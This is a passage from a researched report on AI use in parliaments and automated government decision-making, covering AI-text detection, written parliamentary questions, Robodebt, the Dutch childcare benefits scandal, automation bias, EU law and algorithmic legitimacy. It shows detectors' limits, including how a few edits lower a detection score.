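| UK written statements, January to April 2026 | Share with at least one AI-flagged paragraph | 15% |
| Swedish motions, 2025–26 session | Share with at least one AI-flagged paragraph | 9% |

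These percentages can't be used to rank the three countries' parliaments. The Dutch figure counts a member who used AI for one speech the same as one who used it for fifty, whereas The Economist's figure depends on how many words each member spoke.

### How a detector works

Suvanto and colleagues started with 1,400 texts per country from 2014 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They had a language model summarise each text, then write a new text from the summary alone. This gave them human and AI texts on the same subjects.

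The detector gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The starting weight is

(uses in AI texts − uses in human texts) / (uses in both)

A word that appears 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human ones starts with a weight of (30 − 10) / 40 = 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. The detector classifies a new text as AI-written if the weights of its words and word pairs, plus a constant, add up to zero or more. For example, "United Kingdom" points towards AI and "UK" towards a human writer.

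No single word determines the result. One AI-written passage scored 13.6, and replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK" lowered its score to 8.8. Replacing several more words lowered it to 2.9. When the researchers judged single paragraphs, they ignored UK scores within 5 points of zero as too uncertain, so a few edits would have been enough to keep this passage from being flagged as AI-written. When the researchers asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to make the passage sound more human, its version scored slightly below zero.

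Texts from before ChatGPT show how often a detector wrongly flags human writing as AI. The detector flagged at least one paragraph in 2.35 per cent of the UK texts from 2021. When it assessed each text as a whole, it flagged only one, or 0.13 per cent. This stricter test also flags far fewer recent texts, about 2 per cent of the UK ones in 2026 and 6.5 per cent of the Swedish ones in the latest session.

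Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) reports AI-assisted content in 243 of about 4,200 UK texts. But the yearly rates imply that about 45 of the 243 date from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of them from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the detector wrongly flagged texts at the 2021 rate throughout, about 100 of the 243 would be errors. The rise to 15 per cent in 2026 is much too large for such errors to explain, so the evidence that AI use grew is stronger than the evidence for the total of 243.

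Pangram's makers claim one false alarm in 24,000 texts, and The Economist found that it flagged very few speeches from before ChatGPT as AI-written. Tests on old speeches may understate today's error rate, because people who read a lot of AI writing may start to use its phrases. One MP denied using AI at work although Pangram flagged a quarter of his speeches. He said he and his assistant joked that the assistant's own writing sounded like a chatbot's. At the claimed error rate, an average writer almost certainly would not be wrongly flagged that often, but someone whose normal style resembles AI writing could be.

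### Why AI wording does not show who formed the view

Software that detects AI-written text can't show whether members worked out their own positions, which is the most important part of the work. One member may spend a week studying dental care, decide what she thinks and ask a chatbot to tidy her notes into a speech. Another may type "three minutes on dental care for an opposition MP" and read out the result. A detector could flag both speeches. It would find nothing in the speech of a third member who asked a chatbot which side to take and then wrote every word himself.

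In experiments, suggestions from biased writing assistants changed users' own opinions, mostly without their noticing. A member who asks an AI only for better wording may therefore come away with a slightly different view.

How much this matters depends on what a speech is for. Many speeches mainly put a party's position or a local problem on the record, and AI can do that well. It can also help members who aren't speaking their first language. But members are also supposed to answer objections in a debate, and a speech generated the night before can't address what the previous speaker just said. The Dutch investigation left out interventions, the short exchanges in which members challenge one another, so it can't show whether AI has affected them.

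Other members can check whether a speaker understands her speech by interrupting to ask her to explain a claim. A speaker who understands the speech can answer, whoever wrote it. This works only if speakers accept interruptions, and they can decline when they have just a few minutes to speak or mainly want a clip for social media.

### Bills and amendments

In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used software to produce more than 80 million amendments to a constitutional reform. Voting on them at one a minute would have taken about 150 years without a break. The Senate's president refused to admit the great majority. The software only varied the wording, but a chatbot can make each amendment look like a separate, reasoned proposal, which makes them harder to reject as a group.

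The Italian Senate uses AI software to group similar amendments so that staff can put them in order for a vote. This saves a lot of reading, but amendments with similar wording can have very different effects. For example, citizens can enforce "the minister must publish the data" but not "the minister may publish the data", so someone still has to read the differences within each group. In 2025, the lower house presented an AI tool that helps members draft amendments.

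Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has been developing a set of AI tools called Ulysses since 2018. They classify bills by subject, sort citizens' comments on them, and search for earlier bills when a member asks the Chamber's specialists to draft a new one. The search can show a member that someone has already proposed the same law. She can ignore a poor result without affecting the bill, but the search could also miss an important earlier bill, so the specialists still need to know the subject.

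New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts most government bills, has tested AI for first drafts of explanatory notes. These notes describe a bill's purpose and what each clause does. This use is safer than having AI draft the clauses themselves, because an error in a note doesn't directly change the law. But busy members may read the note instead of the bill, and courts sometimes consult it to find out what a law was for. Writing the note without AI also makes a drafter explain each clause in plain words, which can expose a clause that makes no sense. A drafter who only corrects the AI's version may miss the problem.

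Staff at the European Parliament increasingly encounter AI-written amendments, some of which refer to laws that do not exist, according to a Politico report relayed by Business AM. In one case, an AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice, and legal experts needed two days to demonstrate the error. Such errors can take far longer to refute than to produce, which leaves Parliament's lawyers less time for amendments that might work.

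The office of US Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted a summary of a defence amendment that still included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna correctly told The Washington Post that using AI for a summary was not illegal. Evidently nobody had read the first line carefully, and a less visible error could have gone through the same way. The Economist also mentions an analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's parliament. As with speeches, finding AI text doesn't show whether AI chose the policy or only worded it.

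### Did AI double the number of written questions?

Members of the House of Commons can send ministers written questions, and their answers become part of the public record. Members submitted an average of 296 questions per sitting day between 2010 and 2024, according to *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026) by the Hansard Society, a charity that studies parliament. The average almost doubled from 317 in the second half of 2024 to 604 in the second half of 2025.

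AI is a plausible cause because a chatbot can turn one topic into dozens of questions within seconds. The timing fits too, since wording typical of AI also became common in speeches after 2024. But the Hansard Society lists six other possible causes, including larger staffs, easier electronic submission and websites that count each member's questions. The Society doesn't estimate how much any of them contributed.

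Some of its figures help narrow down the explanations. Formal follow-ups to earlier answers remained between 5 and 8 per cent of all questions, so members chasing poor answers probably weren't the main cause of the rise. The ten members who submitted the most questions accounted for 22 per cent of the total in each half of 2025, so the rise went well beyond a handful of people. However, the typical member's daily rate rose by only 17 per cent between the two halves, while the total rose by 34 per cent. Early day motions, which members use to publicise an issue, also reached 80 per cent above their long-term average. AI could explain the rise in both questions and motions, but so could greater pressure on members to look busy.

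Dutch evidence gives a rough idea of how much of the increase in Westminster's questions AI might explain. An investigation by the broadcaster NOS, mentioned by Qazinform, found that AI had helped with about a quarter of written questions in the Netherlands. A quarter of Westminster's 604 questions would be 151, or about half of the increase over the long-term average. This estimate assumes that members would have asked none of the 151 without AI, though the share of questions written with AI's help could be higher at Westminster.

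The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026) says that Commons clerks blamed AI for the rise in written questions. But in the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), the two senior clerks who gave evidence in June described the pressure on their office without naming AI as the cause. Alan Campbell, the minister who manages the government's business in the Commons, told the committee that AI "may be one reason". He also pointed out that 80 per cent of members had less than six years' experience, and that oppositions have long used questions to tire ministers out.

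To test whether AI leads members to ask more parliamentary questions, researchers could find out when each member's office started using it, then check whether that office's questions increased faster than those of similar offices that had not yet started. Running the questions through an AI detector would not settle this, because most are only a sentence or two long and detectors are less reliable on short texts.

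### Do more questions mean more scrutiny?

More written questions can mean more scrutiny of the government, especially by the opposition. In the second half of 2025, Labour members who asked any questions averaged 34 each, and those from other parties averaged 124. Members of the governing party can often speak to a minister privately instead. One heavy user of written questions, quoted in Radio Royal's *Number of written questions to government departments doubles in a year*, compares his questions to chess moves, each of which starts a series that gradually gets to the detail.

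However, the clerks have decided to check questions less strictly because there are so many of them, although the rules haven't changed. They contact members about questions that are unclear, repeated or unsupported, and did so for 15 per cent of questions in the 2024–26 session but 6 per cent in the session that began in May 2026. The latest figure is just below the range in the previous parliament, when the rate varied between 7 and 21 per cent, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2025).

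Members submitted 800 written questions on one day in 2026. Only 40 members could reach that number by each submitting the 20 questions that the electronic system allows per day. On another day, one member submitted 16 questions, seven of which repeated questions the same member had already asked. The clerks found the repeats with a new AI tool that, according to Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), lists earlier questions that are at least 80 per cent similar. Staff then decide whether a question is a duplicate.

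The government estimates that an average answer costs £230. For about 80,000 questions, that comes to the £18.5 million for 2025 reported in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Leader of the House of Commons* (2026). The £230 is the 2012 estimate of £164 adjusted for inflation but not for changes in the work since then, and Campbell suspects it is too low. By this estimate, answering the 2,866 questions that one member submitted in 2025 cost about £660,000. The annual total is tiny compared with government spending of more than £1 trillion a year, but the questions also take up the time of the officials who know the subject and the ministers who must approve the answers.

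When a department has too many questions to answer, it can give shorter and vaguer replies. Members may then ask again, which adds to the pressure. Campbell acknowledged that the volume of questions may be harming the quality of answers, though he also blamed departments that give parliament too little priority. If departments start drafting their answers with AI too, a minister could sign a reply when nobody has thought about either the question or the answer.

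A lower daily limit would make members choose their questions more carefully. The Hansard Society calculates that a limit of ten would affect few members, but nearly all the members who ask the most questions belong to the opposition, so the government would benefit. Members could also use AI to ask fewer questions. A chatbot could compare 40 old answers on dental waiting lists, find the year or region that ministers never mention, and help draft one question about it. In Congress, a subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses and help write questions for them. People familiar with the House's operations told The Washington Post that it adopted AI quickly in part to keep pace with the government agencies it oversees.

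### Should members have to disclose AI use?

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, published voluntary guidelines on AI in 2024. It advises parliaments to start with low-risk uses, keep people responsible for decisions and label documents written with AI, including the name and version of the tool. Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosure of AI use in any of the UK or Swedish texts they checked, and call this an "egregious violation" of the guidelines. That seems too strong, given that the guidelines are not binding.

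They also criticise the IPU for advising parliaments to say when AI output is "probabilistic rather than factual". A language model produces both true and false text from probabilities, so this distinction would not help a reader spot an error.

Binding rules for members are rare and often weaker than those for staff. European Parliament staff have had to disclose AI use since 2024, but members don't have to do so for speeches or amendments. Requiring this of members might mean changing the Parliament's Rules of Procedure. The US House bars its offices from putting constituents' personal information into chatbots, making deepfakes, or using AI to make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. Most staff who spoke to The Washington Post didn't know the rules, and nobody the newspaper asked knew of anyone punished for breaking them. Senator Elissa Slotkin set stricter rules for her own office,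 which ban using AI to write final versions of speeches and include unannounced checks.

Supporters of disclosure argue that voters choose a person to speak for them and should know when AI has written that person's words. A poll for The Economist found that British voters strongly disapprove of politicians using AI to write, and dislike it most in speeches. Unlike a human speechwriter, AI comes from companies that parliament may have to regulate. Steve Yemm, a Labour MP who openly uses AI, gave a speech asking whether society was being reshaped to serve technology companies, and the AI-detection tool Pangram rated the whole speech as AI-written.

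Opponents of a disclosure rule can reply that members have never had to name their speechwriters. A general label would also not distinguish between using AI to correct a comma and using it to invent an argument, and it might soon appear on almost everything. Since voters dislike AI speeches, a member who discloses AI use may lose support to one who keeps quiet. The rule also can't be enforced fairly with AI detectors, because they make mistakes and miss edited text.

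The case for disclosure is stronger when members have to say what AI did. Voters learn little from "AI shortened this speech", but other members who read "AI proposed this amendment and my office checked it" know where to look for mistakes. Parliaments can enforce accuracy more easily than disclosure. The Commons already makes members responsible for the facts in their questions. A parliament could also require members to link to every law an amendment cites, so that clerks can quickly reject references to laws that don't exist, whether a person or a chatbot invented them.

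## Do officials stay in control of decisions they hand to machines?

Officials usually keep the legal power to overrule a machine, but they often lack the time, information or incentive to use it well. In the two best-documented failures, in Australia and the Netherlands, people in government knew of serious problems for years while the systems kept running. Experiments also show that a person who checks a machine's decisions can introduce more mistakes than she removes.

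### How Robodebt calculated a debt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The benefits depended on recipients' earnings each fortnight, which recipients reported themselves. The tax office had only their annual earnings. The scheme spread these evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and treated a gap between the average and the reported earnings as a sign of overpayment.

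Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the second half. Under a simplified version of the rules, she may earn $150 a fortnight before the benefit falls by 50 cents for each further dollar. She earned nothing while on benefit, so she owes nothing. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. At that income she would have been entitled to only $125 a fortnight, so the scheme would reclaim $425 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,525.

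Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people with irregular hours, and especially for students, because Australia's tax and academic years don't coincide.

Robodebt was simple automation, with no machine learning or predictions. Anyone could have checked its sums on paper, so officials can't claim it was too complex to understand. The main change was that staff stopped looking into each case. They had checked about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by asking employers for records. By late 2016 the department was sending roughly that many letters a week, and recipients had to find old payslips to disprove the averaged income figures. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* describes debt notices that went out "without human oversight".

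The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

### Why Robodebt lasted four years

Before the launch, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the law. The scheme went ahead without a change in the law, as a budget measure that promised large savings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found in 2023 that the government's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It also heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions about legality.

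The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly ruled against income averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued regardless. Each ruling applied only to the person who had brought the case, and the tribunal did not publish it. The department could therefore cancel that person's debt, decide not to appeal, and keep sending letters to everyone else.

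Other watchdogs did little better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, published a report on the scheme in 2017 that did not settle whether it was legal. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a legal blog, notes that the royal commission made damning comments about the Ombudsman's office. A Senate committee recommended in 2017 that the government suspend the scheme, but it couldn't order the government to act. Ministers later refused to give senators the government's legal advice on the scheme.

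Journalists and campaigners had made the problem public early on. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, dates the heavy public criticism to 2016, three years before the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts. A court case ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, had brought an earlier test case, but the department reduced that client's debt to zero before a judge could rule. In a second case, in November 2019, the government conceded that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful, and the Federal Court declared it so. A $1.2 billion settlement with victims followed in 2020.

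### The Dutch rule and the Dutch model

Machine learning was only part of the problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance, which covers up to 96 per cent of costs for those on low incomes. It pays in advance, based on an estimate, and checks the details afterwards.

Under its "all or nothing" rule, the authority could reclaim the entire allowance for the year if a parent's own contribution was slightly short or a signature was missing. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by legal experts at the Council of Europe, cites annual allowances of around €30,000, which some parents had to repay for several years. The experts considered the law rigid but judged that the authority had chosen this harsh reading of it.

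From 2013, a risk model helped decide whose claims officials would check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. The model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application by adding up weighted points for several dozen risk factors. One factor was citizenship, and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The authority automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official.

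The official could label an applicant a fraudster but had no information about why the score was high, so it was hard to judge whether the model had found a real problem. Payments to the family also stopped as soon as it was selected, before anyone had established a mistake. The authority also had a financial reason to find mistakes, because it had to recover the €25 million a year it received for extra checks.

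Removing the model would not have prevented the scandal. The model affected who was checked, while the all-or-nothing rule determined how much an error cost them. Officials also suspected whole groups without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. In another operation, they assumed that 80 per cent of parents at a childminding agency were "bad", but found no fraud. Between 2012 and 2019, the authority accused roughly 25,000 to 35,000 people of malice or gross negligence, which prevented them from arranging an affordable repayment plan. According to figures in the Venice Commission's opinion, 94 per cent of these accusations were unjustified.

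### Who could have stopped it

In 2004, the advisory division of the Dutch Council of State recommended adding a hardship clause to a draft benefits law so that officials could depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused because the benefits office was supposed to run like a machine, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry. Parliament passed the law without a general hardship clause.

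Ministers received warnings but didn't act on them. In early 2013 Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, was told in a memo that parents at one childcare organisation had to repay large sums, and he asked no further questions. Eric Wiebes, then the junior finance minister, learned of the all-or-nothing approach in late 2014 and asked about it, but left it in place. Responsibility was also split, because one ministry set the policy and another collected the money.

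In 2017 a senior legal adviser at the tax authority wrote a memo about serious problems in the system. In October 2020 parliament received a version without the most important passages, and it did not receive the full memo until that December. Until members saw the full warning, they couldn't properly question a minister about it.

Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed to the judicial division of the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The Council had earlier recommended a hardship clause in its advisory role, but its judicial division upheld the all-or-nothing approach. It changed its interpretation only in October 2019, although parliament had not changed the law. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the court apologised to parents in 2021.

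Parliament had also known about the high repayments since 2014, yet few members pursued the matter before 2019. The Venice Commission heard that governing parties strongly discouraged their members from criticising ministers, because Dutch coalitions often have very small majorities. Pieter Omtzigt, whose party was in government, pursued the scandal anyway, together with Renske Leijten from the opposition. One of the members involved told DutchNews.nl (2021) that the investigation took three years of almost full-time work with another member and two journalists, using parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests.

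Parents' lawyers brought the cases to the press, and the National Ombudsman published a critical report in 2017. The parliamentary inquiry followed in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. The Council of Europe press release *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) describes it as somewhat reassuring that these mechanisms eventually worked. The correction came too late for families who had already lost their homes or gone into debt.

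### When a human check adds errors

In both countries officials had the power to reject the computer's result. Even officials who use that power regularly may not improve the decisions.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30 per cent of the wrong ones, which corrects 30 errors and leaves 70. She also rejects 5 per cent of the 900 right ones, which creates 45 new errors. The total is 115 errors, compared with 100 without her review.

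She is six times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, but there are nine times as many right ones. If she still rejected 5 per cent of the right recommendations, she would have to catch more than 45 per cent of the wrong ones to reduce the number of errors. If she instead rejected only 2 per cent of the right recommendations and caught the same share of wrong ones as now, there would be 88 errors.

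As a system improves, it gets harder for an official to improve on its recommendations by reviewing them. If only 10 in 1,000 are wrong and she rejects 5 per cent of the right ones, she creates about 50 errors, which is more than she would remove even if she caught all 10 mistakes.

The example assumes that every rejection reverses the decision and that all errors are equally harmful, but neither has to be true. An office can treat a rejection as a reason to ask a colleague or phone the claimant, which would catch some of the reviewer's mistakes. And if her 30 corrections stop people from losing their homes while most of her 45 mistakes cause small overpayments, the review may be well worth having.

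As with the Polish clerks, an agency couldn't detect the problem by counting rejections. This reviewer rejects 75 recommendations. A perfect judge who ran out of time might also reject 75, but would leave only 25 errors. The agency could tell the two apart by mixing in cases whose correct answer it already knows.

### Do people defer to machines?

Automation bias occurs in some settings but not all. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, report three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants had to decide which teacher should lose a contract, using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert.

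The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' apparent ethnic background. Participants followed a negative prediction more readily when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. The pattern did not depend on whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm, so it looks like ordinary prejudice that a machine's advice can make seem justified. A human reviewer who does this could make a fair algorithm's results unfair by correcting its mistakes for some groups but not others.

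The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the benefits scandal, and the researchers suspect that the publicity had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the effect may fade as memories of the scandal do.

These participants read short scenarios, whereas benefit officials handle case after case under time pressure, as the Polish job-centre clerks did, and may have to justify disagreeing with the machine to a manager. An experiment without those pressures probably understates how often officials defer to the machine.

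### Experiments with language models

Older algorithms usually gave officials a score. A language model can also give reasons, which may help a reviewer spot a mistake or may make the mistake more convincing. Recent experiments, mostly with doctors and volunteers, have found good and bad effects.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with access to advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who saw only sound advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, but it did not fully protect them from the faulty advice.

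Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) found a similar pattern in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which tested people on reasoning puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. People with access to an AI were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. On those figures, access to the AI would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about 38 per cent of the time. Relying on the AI can therefore be sensible overall, even though doing so makes people worse at catching its mistakes.

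Other trials found clear benefits. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomly gave 92 doctors either GPT-4 and their usual reference materials or those materials alone. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on decisions about patient care. But GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so it is less clear that the doctors improved on the AI's decisions.

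*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) tested a different arrangement in 15 Kenyan clinics. The clinician examined the patient and recorded a decision, while a language model checked the record in the background and raised an alert if it found a likely problem. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The study, which OpenAI helped run, found no clear difference in patients' recovery. The design is still promising for government offices because the person has to form a view before seeing any alert.

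*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they outperformed both when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, presumably because such people know when to ignore it. In the child protection trial described earlier, where an algorithm's support reduced harm, workers also had information about families that the algorithm lacked.

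### What oversight rules leave out

Many governments require a person to review an algorithm's output but don't check whether the review works. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. The policies can also cause harm, because promising human review makes it easier to introduce a faulty system and then blame the front-line official when it goes wrong.

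Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives could then review and reject the plan. These requirements would have exposed Robodebt quickly, since testing income averaging on a few hundred real cases would have revealed debts that didn't exist.

Tests take time, and under Green's proposal an agency may keep using a slow or biased manual process while it waits for approval. The standard would be more balanced if agencies had to test the existing human process in the same way. Otherwise, an agency might reject a machine that makes 100 errors without knowing that the officials it would replace make 150. Greater accuracy would not settle whether the machine's decisions are legitimate.

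### AI that drafts and cuts regulations

American agencies have begun to use AI to review regulations, where one error can affect everyone a rule covers. In July 2025 The Washington Post described a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration unit set up to cut spending. According to a presentation the newspaper obtained, the tool would examine about 200,000 federal rules and mark half of them for removal because no law required them. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

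The housing department had already used the tool for decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day. An employee said the tool had several times wrongly flagged a regulation as based on a misreading of the law. Even when the tool correctly finds that no law requires a rule, officials still have to decide whether the rule is worth keeping, because a law may allow an agency to set safety standards without requiring any particular one.

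ProPublica's *Government by AI?* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini and had used it on an unpublished aviation rule. The department wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its top lawyer told staff that the rules only had to be "good enough", not perfect.

American law provides some checks on such drafts. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its choices, and a court can strike down a rule that lacks adequate reasons. But these checks depend on someone outside the agency noticing the mistake and having the money to sue. People may miss it if the agency publishes hundreds of proposals at once. An experienced official who knows why a clause exists could catch the mistake much earlier, if the agency still employs her and gives her enough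 time to review the draft.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

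Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could try to avoid it by having an official approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the bank couldn't explain the score to the applicant, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

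The same reasoning could apply to a government agency that almost always follows a risk score, though the case concerned private lending. The reasoning probably wouldn't cover a score that only triggers a genuine investigation, but selection by the Dutch model also stopped payments immediately. In a 2025 case about the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable account of how a system used their data, and that a bare formula is not enough.

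Article 22 of the GDPR may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret and overrule their output, and stop them. Authorities must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Dutch arrangement, in which officials saw a high score but not the reasons for it, would have had difficulty meeting these requirements.

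The AI Act probably would not cover Robodebt, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to simple calculations as well as neural networks. Judging by the harm Robodebt did, a law that covers only sophisticated systems leaves out some of the most dangerous ones.

The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice, so awareness is a low standard. An agency could meet the Act's aim more convincingly by measuring how many planted errors its reviewers catch and how many correct results they overturn.

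These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has deferred them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Meanwhile, governments continue to profile people for fraud. According to a May 2026 NL Times headline, a commission cited discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling and urged a halt (NL Times, *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*).

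## If machines made better decisions, would those decisions be legitimate?

On most theories of legitimacy, better results would count in a machine's favour, but they wouldn't by themselves give it, or the people who run it, the right to decide. Which results are better is also often a political judgment. A new fraud detector that catches more fraud but accuses more honest people is an improvement only to someone who thinks the extra fraud caught justifies the extra false accusations.

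Legitimacy concerns the right to make binding decisions, not their quality. Drivers have to obey an elected council's parking rule even if it is foolish, while a passer-by with better ideas about parking can't fine anyone.

### Why opacity threatens legitimacy

The legal philosopher John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" to mean government organised around computer algorithms, which collect and sort the information and so limit what people in the system can do. No machine has to seize power for this to happen, and officials may still sign every decision. Danaher's concern is less with privacy than with opacity, meaning that people can't understand the basis of the decisions. He argues as follows:

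1. A legitimate decision procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The second premise would fail if governments could choose systems that people understand. Danaher thinks this is possible in principle but very difficult. Companies and agencies keep their systems secret to protect a product or to stop people from gaming them. Machine-learning models are often opaque even to their programmers. A new program also usually depends on many older ones written by other teams, so understanding the new program alone explains little about the whole system.

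The first premise depends on how much people need to understand. Danaher gives the example of a system that selects taxpayers for audits. He thinks people need to know more than that the system looks for likely tax evaders. For the state to respect them as equals when it uses force against them, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind the selection, though not every technical detail.

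Much of existing government falls short of this standard, since few taxpayers could explain how human officials choose whom to audit. Danaher replies that relying on experts is a compromise we should improve on if we can. That is a reasonable ideal, but the argument counts against algorithms in particular only if they make decisions harder to examine than the offices they replace. A secret machine-learning model probably does, but a published points formula may not.

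Good results make the problem worse because they encourage governments to rely on systems nobody can follow. Danaher compares this to Amazon's warehouses, where software places each item wherever a shelf has room. This saves space and time, but workers can no longer find anything without the software's directions. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pressure on officials, who find it harder to second-guess a system as its performance improves.

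Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both procedure and results, so a decision by an opaque system could still be legitimate if it improved results enough to justify some loss of understanding.

### Knowing best and having the right to rule

Danaher modelled his argument on an older debate about rule by experts, or epistocracy. The case for it, as he restates it from the philosopher David Estlund, has four steps:

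1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and we should judge procedures by those outcomes.
2. Some people know better than others which outcomes these are.
3. If those people hold power, procedures are more likely to be legitimate.
4. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if an elite with superior knowledge makes them.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people are better judges of them. But he denies that knowing better gives someone the right to rule, an inference he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

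Estlund argues instead that a justification for political power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Many mistaken views qualify, though some views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule, do not. He argues that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it wouldn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Similarly, reasonable people can doubt that a particular group of experts knows best, and their doubt matters even if the experts are right.

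Researchers can test a machine in public, which they can't do with a wise ruler. If a system predicts which benefit claims contain undeclared income, people on the left and right can compare its predictions with what investigators find. They can't check in the same way whether it gives false accusations the right weight. *Political Authority and Expertise* makes a related point about human experts, that political decisions often concern complex issues on which no sufficiently robust expertise exists.

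### The case for judging by results

If a machine would wrongly refuse benefits to fewer families than officials do, keeping the officials leaves some families without money they are owed. Those families may not care much that a person made the mistake. Someone who defends the officials' procedure has to explain why it justifies leaving them without it.

The economist Bryan Caplan challenged Estlund on this in a 2006 Cato Unbound debate. In *The Bossy Majority*, he points out that majorities also order people about, often without knowing better. A panel of economists that stops a majority from imposing a tariff protects consumers from that majority. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, he finds "because I know best" a more satisfactory claim to power than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test is circular, presumably because much depends on who decides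 which objections count.

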